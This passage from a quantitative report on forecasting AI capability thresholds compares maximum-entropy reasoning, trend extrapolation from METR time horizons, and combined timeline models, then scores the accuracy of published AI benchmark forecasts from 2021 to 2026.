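An objective Bayesian can reply that these forecasters left out evidence and then blamed the rule for the result. The rising scores are evidence, so in Williamson's logic they belong among the premises, before any equivocation. A forecaster who derives the interval from 0 to 0.26 from the ten noes alone has ignored the scores, and no rule for choosing a value within that interval can correct the omission.

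Suppose she includes the trend. She doesn't know how widely the scores scatter, but she is confident that the standard deviation is between 2 and 10 points, so the chance that the eleventh model crosses is between 0.66 and 0.98. Maximum entropy still selects the value in that range closest to 0.5, but that value is now 0.66, which is far more sensible than 0.26.

The same approach works for dates, but the result depends on how much of the trend she states. If her only premise is that the expected wait is 9.5 months, the maximum-entropy distribution, counting every month equally, is exponential. It has a constant hazard rate and gives a 27% chance of a crossing within three months and 85% within 18. This distribution uses only the endpoint of the trend line. If she adds that the standard deviation is 4.6 months, the result is close to the normal curve used for the trend column above, and the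 two chances become 8% and 97%. To handle several thresholds, she would need another premise about how they are linked.

The reply succeeds as a defence of the logic, but it is much less useful to someone who wants a forecast. Nearly everything now depends on which premises she accepts, and people who agree on every score disagree about those. With a scatter of 5 points, the eleventh model has an 80% chance of crossing if the line continues, but a 21% chance if progress has levelled off at 86. A cautious forecaster who can't exclude either possibility has an interval that includes 1/2, so she must report 1/2, as she did before the first test, and her ten scores have no effect on her forecast.

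### When the slope changes

A trend forecaster has to decide which period of past data to fit. METR's January revision contains three defensible choices. Starting from 27 hours, the projected wait for the 167-hour threshold is more than twice as long under the slowest trend as under the fastest.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Months from 27 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 17 |
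| Since 2023 | 131 days | 11 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 8 |

The choice resembles choosing when to start the clock for the time-invariant rule, but here a forecaster can use the scores as a partial guide by checking whether recent models lie above the older trend line. In cybersecurity, they repeatedly did. AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the new projection too.

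Progress may not have sped up everywhere. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four metrics and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The fourth metric had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so a change would have been hard to detect. Progress may be slower toward thresholds that depend on skills that are harder to check.

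Slopes can also fall. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted METR's data with S-shaped curves, one for the underlying models and one for the gains from reasoning. The fit implied a plateau in the near future unless there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. No plateau had appeared by November, which counts against the forecast but not decisively against the idea behind it, since a series of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can look like steady exponential growth. The exception for breakthroughs makes the theory hard to test and of little use for predicting dates.

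A forecaster can try to do better by modelling what drives the slope. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, noted that time horizons and computing power had both grown at constant rates since 2019. They modelled how compute contributes to better algorithms and derived that the horizon's growth must be proportional to compute's. Under OpenAI's compute projections, models would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation implies. However, their model assumes that AI cannot keep accelerating research without more compute. METR has since attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself, which makes that assumption look doubtful.

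When a trend breaks, forecasts depend on whether it jumped once or became steeper. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but that the company's unreleased models fit a steeper slope. A single jump brings every later threshold crossing forward by the same number of months, while a steeper slope brings the most distant crossings forward the most.

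Some thresholds are defined as a break in the trend. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, includes progress at twice the baseline rate. A forecaster who extends a straight line assumes a constant rate, and so gives such a doubling zero probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tests for it by comparing slopes on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The baseline was 16.4 points a year. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 152 when Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026, and Claude Mythos scored 161 on 7 April. That is a rate of about 54 points a year, more than three times the baseline. But the two dates are only 61 days apart, and if Anthropic had overestimated the gap between the models by five points, the rate would be 1.5 times the baseline, below the threshold.

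### Tests that run out

Trend forecasts need tests that the newest models still sometimes fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could complete nearly all of the tasks. It covers 3.6 doublings, so at the November pace it alone spreads the forecast date for crossing a threshold over 13 months. Adding long tasks is expensive because METR has to find skilled people to spend days on each. In the January suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

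Another way to address the problem is to combine many tests, so that a new one is in use before models reach the top score on an old one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a common scale and found that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend for three years and converting it into METR's measure gave a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide even though it assumes that the trend holds.

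Choosing a scale for task length raises the same question as choosing which quantity to be indifferent over. METR's trend line is straight when each doubling of human time counts as an equal step, but each doubling need not add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably explains some of the growth between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at an hour. It can't explain the speed of growth since then, because the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

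A trend can fit benchmark results well and still give the wrong date for a threshold that depends on real work, such as replacing a company's researchers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of 18 months, and Naam argues that the real horizon is also growing more slowly. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has published much less of this data, but it is still a good reason not to read the date of such a threshold directly off METR's chart.

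Some thresholds have no trend line to extend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest tests include a task in which models design new evaluations for AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Judgement of that kind is part of what a research threshold requires. A row of zeros on this task is as uninformative as the ARC-AGI-3 scores were in March. In such cases a forecaster has to go back to counting failures, and a first-trial probability taken from comparable projects is about the best starting point available.

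### Combining a trend with a prior

A forecaster who only partly trusts a trend can split her credence between the trend forecast and the time-invariant rule. Suppose that for the 167-hour threshold she gives 70% to the trend forecast and 30% to the rule, counting from 2019, in case the trend is about to fail. Her chance of a crossing is then 38% within 9.5 months and 73% within 18. If 18 months pass without a crossing, she reweights the two forecasts by how well each predicted the wait. A wait that long had a 3% chance under the trend forecast and an 84% chance under the rule, so the trend's share drops from 70% to 8%. Her hazard rate rises as the predicted date approaches and falls once it is well past, which neither forecast does alone.

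Current timelines models combine the two differently, extending trends but placing prior distributions on the inputs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they no longer rely on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or even whether a finite one would be enough. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had cut his own estimate of the required horizon from three years to one. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

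They therefore added two more trends, in company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version of the uplift model, Kokotajlo's central guesses are that uplift is 2 today, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

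Each author then weighted the three methods. Their overall forecasts from August, which assume that companies go as fast as they can, agree on the early dates and differ enormously on the late ones:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

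The late dates, much like the 30% in the mixture, allow for the possibility that the trends stop short of the threshold. The data give little guidance on how probable that is, which is why three people who built a model together can make forecasts forty years apart.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's investigation of Anthropic to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of the August distributions had given a less than 4% probability to a speed-up that large by November. The group kept the model and discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate, which is ordinary Bayesian conditioning. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers, was February 2027. A straight extrapolation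 of research taste, the skill of choosing which research to pursue, gave July or September.

All the authors now expect that milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. But conditioning can only select from futures the model already contains. When so few remain, either 2026 was an unusual year under a good model or the model was wrong. The authors lean towards the second explanation and list several possible errors, but the February 2027 date depends on the first.

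## How threshold forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have published predictions of AI test scores since 2021, and most of those predictions have been too low. In the largest review so far, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The published results can also be used to calculate how forecasts based on an indifference prior would have scored.

### Early surprises

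In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on several benchmarks, or standard tests. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, forecasters expected 12.7% by mid-2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023, close to the middle of his own forecast. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Forecasters on another platform, Hypermind, badly underestimated progress in the first year and did so again in the second on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams.

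An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other signs of progress, such as growth in compute and in research publications.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and climate, and the others "superforecasters" with strong records on earlier questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

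| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

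The institute also scored two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, and it slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. This is good evidence for trend lines in general, but weaker evidence about AI, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which are easy for both rules. The pooled result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad medal.

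### One-year forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress for the end of 2025. As AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains, the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part. OpenAI announced its o3 model midway through, which raised the best known scores on two of the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

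| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents also came close on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research scored on a scale where human experts get 1. They forecast 1.1, and the result was 1.13. About a third of the respondents also gave ranges meant to contain the answer 80% of the time. On the five benchmarks, those ranges contained it 81% of the time on average.

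The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because the overall median combined errors in opposite directions. The median was well below the eventual score before o3 and somewhat too high after it. After seeing o3's sudden jump, forecasters slightly overestimated the chance of another in the next year.

The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They underestimated revenue even though they were unusually inclined to expect fast progress. Half of them thought that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030.

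Some forecasts have instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described an especially rapid rise in AI abilities. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation and the speed-up of AI research were behind.

### The expert panel

The institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

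In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that this score meant five problems out of fifteen. By a simple binomial calculation, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The forecast was probably too low, but fifteen problems are too few to tell by how much.

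In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. The experts' median implies a doubling every 216 days, calculated here from the 1.5-hour and 3.4-hour horizons and their dates. That is slower than all three trends METR had fitted in January, the slowest of which was a doubling every 196 days. METR's middle trend of 131 days would have given about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. Those trends describe horizons at 50% reliability, so the comparison is rough, but the experts seem to have discounted the recent pace.

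In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel, describes making a similar mistake. He predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best model reached 94% by September. He had been unsure whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. This resembles indifference between two slopes. It would have been sensible if there were no evidence in the scores about which slope was right, but the faster one continued. Todd found that company leaders came closest, with predictions that were usually a little too early.

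The least accurate forecasts were about mathematics. In August and September 2025 the institute asked 277 of its experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million reward. *Wave 2* (2025) reports their median probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI researchers in an earlier survey that Todd cites gave a median date of around 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes.

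Many of the sceptical experts had reasoned from the fact that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Although the experts knew a great deal about AI, their median forecasts for the first five years were nearly the same as those of the time-invariant rule, which uses only the time since the prize was announced. After 25 years without an AI solution, the rule gives 8% by the end of 2027, 17% by 2030 and 38% by 2040.

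### How indifference would have scored

None of these studies scored an indifferent forecaster, so the comparisons that follow are new calculations from their published figures.

The AI Digest survey included the cleanest cases for this report's problem, because it asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for AI models in several areas during 2025. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. Epoch AI resolved all three as yes. The forecasts have an average Brier score of

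(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²)/3 = 0.258.

Forecasting 50% each time would have given a Brier score of 0.250 and a log loss of 0.693, compared with a log loss of 0.715 for the actual forecasts. Even odds therefore scored better on both measures, but by so little that a forecast of 35% instead of 30% on the second question would have reversed the Brier result.

Even odds beat the forecasters much more clearly on the Olympiad medal, but only for someone who happens to ask whether a medal will come by July 2025. Even odds on that question would have a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. But the tournament question was about the year of the first medal. Someone in 2022 who spread her belief evenly over the years to 2100 would have given about 4% to a medal by mid-2025, which falls between the two groups' forecasts.

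A single surprise is also weak evidence that 2.3% was a bad forecast. Superforecasters give low probabilities to many events, and most of those events don't happen. Assigning 50% to every event they rated at 2.3% would give a better average Brier score only if more than 26% of those events happened.

For the benchmark scores, an indifferent forecaster could treat every score between the starting score and 100% as equally likely and forecast the midpoint. This works surprisingly well on the four percentage benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. The midpoints miss the results by an average of 12.8 points if she starts from the scores after o3, and by 9.6 points if she starts from the scores before it. The medians of the 421 respondents missed by 10.1 points, and a forecast of no change from the scores after o3 would have missed by 30.

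This success comes from how benchmarks are designed, not from the principle of indifference. Researchers build benchmarks so that current models fail most of the questions and better ones can pass, so a score somewhere in the middle of the remaining range is a reasonable guess for a year later. The midpoint rule did badly on another question in the same survey, which asked what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The starting figure was about 0.4%, so the rule gives about 50%, but the actual figure was 0.6%.

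### Scoring the answers for the eleventh model

In the ten-model example, forecasts for the eleventh model range from 0.045 to 0.80, and we can calculate the penalty for each under both outcomes. The last column of the table shows how often such thresholds would have to be crossed for each forecast to have the best average Brier score of those listed.

| Answer | Brier if it crosses | Brier if it does not | Log loss if it crosses | Log loss if it does not | Best if crossings occur |
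|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (trend in the scores) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 | over 65% of the time |
| 0.50 (even odds) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 38–65% |
| 0.26 (most equivocal point) | 0.55 | 0.07 | 1.35 | 0.30 | 19–38% |
| 0.13 (midpoint of the interval) | 0.76 | 0.02 | 2.04 | 0.14 | 11–19% |
| 0.10 (least worst-case log-loss regret) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 9–11% |
| 0.083 (Laplace) | 0.84 | 0.007 | 2.48 | 0.09 | 7–9% |
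| 0.06 (Martin's estimate) | 0.88 | 0.004 | 2.81 | 0.06 | 5–7% |
| 0.045 (Jeffreys's prior) | 0.91 | 0.002 | 3.09 | 0.05 | under 5% |

The higher forecast always scores better if the model crosses the threshold, and the lower one does if it doesn't, so one result can't settle which method is best. Over many cases, the forecast nearer to the true frequency has the better average Brier score. A forecast of 0.26 therefore beats Laplace's 0.083 if the true frequency is above about 17%, the midpoint between them. Under log loss, the cutoff is about 16%.

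OpenAI's three changes of risk rating in a year might suggest that models cross such thresholds more than 17% of the time, but those forecasts covered a whole year and the example concerns one release. If a developer releases five models a year, a 17% chance per release means a 61% chance of a crossing within the year. If the three changes were independent, the fact that all three happened is compatible, at the 95% level, with any yearly chance above 37%. If the same general improvement caused all of them, they are closer to a single case, which is compatible with any chance above 5%. These results don't yet show whether 0.26 or 0.083 is the better default.

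### Shared causes and disputed verdicts

The benchmark results also share causes. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. Reasoning models improved quickly in 2025, which raised scores on all five. If that progress had stalled, the forecasters would probably have been too optimistic on most of them. Five good forecasts made in the same year should therefore get much less weight than five made in separate decades.

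The choice of questions also favours even odds. People rarely write a forecasting question about a threshold that every model has already passed, or about one that nobody expects a model to reach soon, so most questions are about thresholds that looked uncertain to somebody. Even odds would be much less accurate for a safety team that has to watch every threshold in its policy, including the remote ones.

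Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions also isn't a good guide to whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100.

Forecasters can also disagree about whether a crossing took place. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so a fourth question about its risk ratings never resolved. After Steinhardt scored the 2023 forecasts, a reader pointed to a MATH result of 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Another reader, who had helped collect the human scores, replied that the test was meant to be taken without a calculator. Some question writers avoid the problem by naming a judge. One question in the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that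 AGI exists, so forecasters must predict his opinion rather than AI capability itself.

The Navier–Stokes proof raised similar doubts. The solution includes an outside force acting on the fluid, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether that met the terms of the prize. According to Quanta Magazine, the prize version allows such a force if it is mathematically smooth. But Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) also requires that the AI operate independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. A forecaster who had answered September 2026 would have been right about the mathematics but could still lose points while the paper was under peer review.
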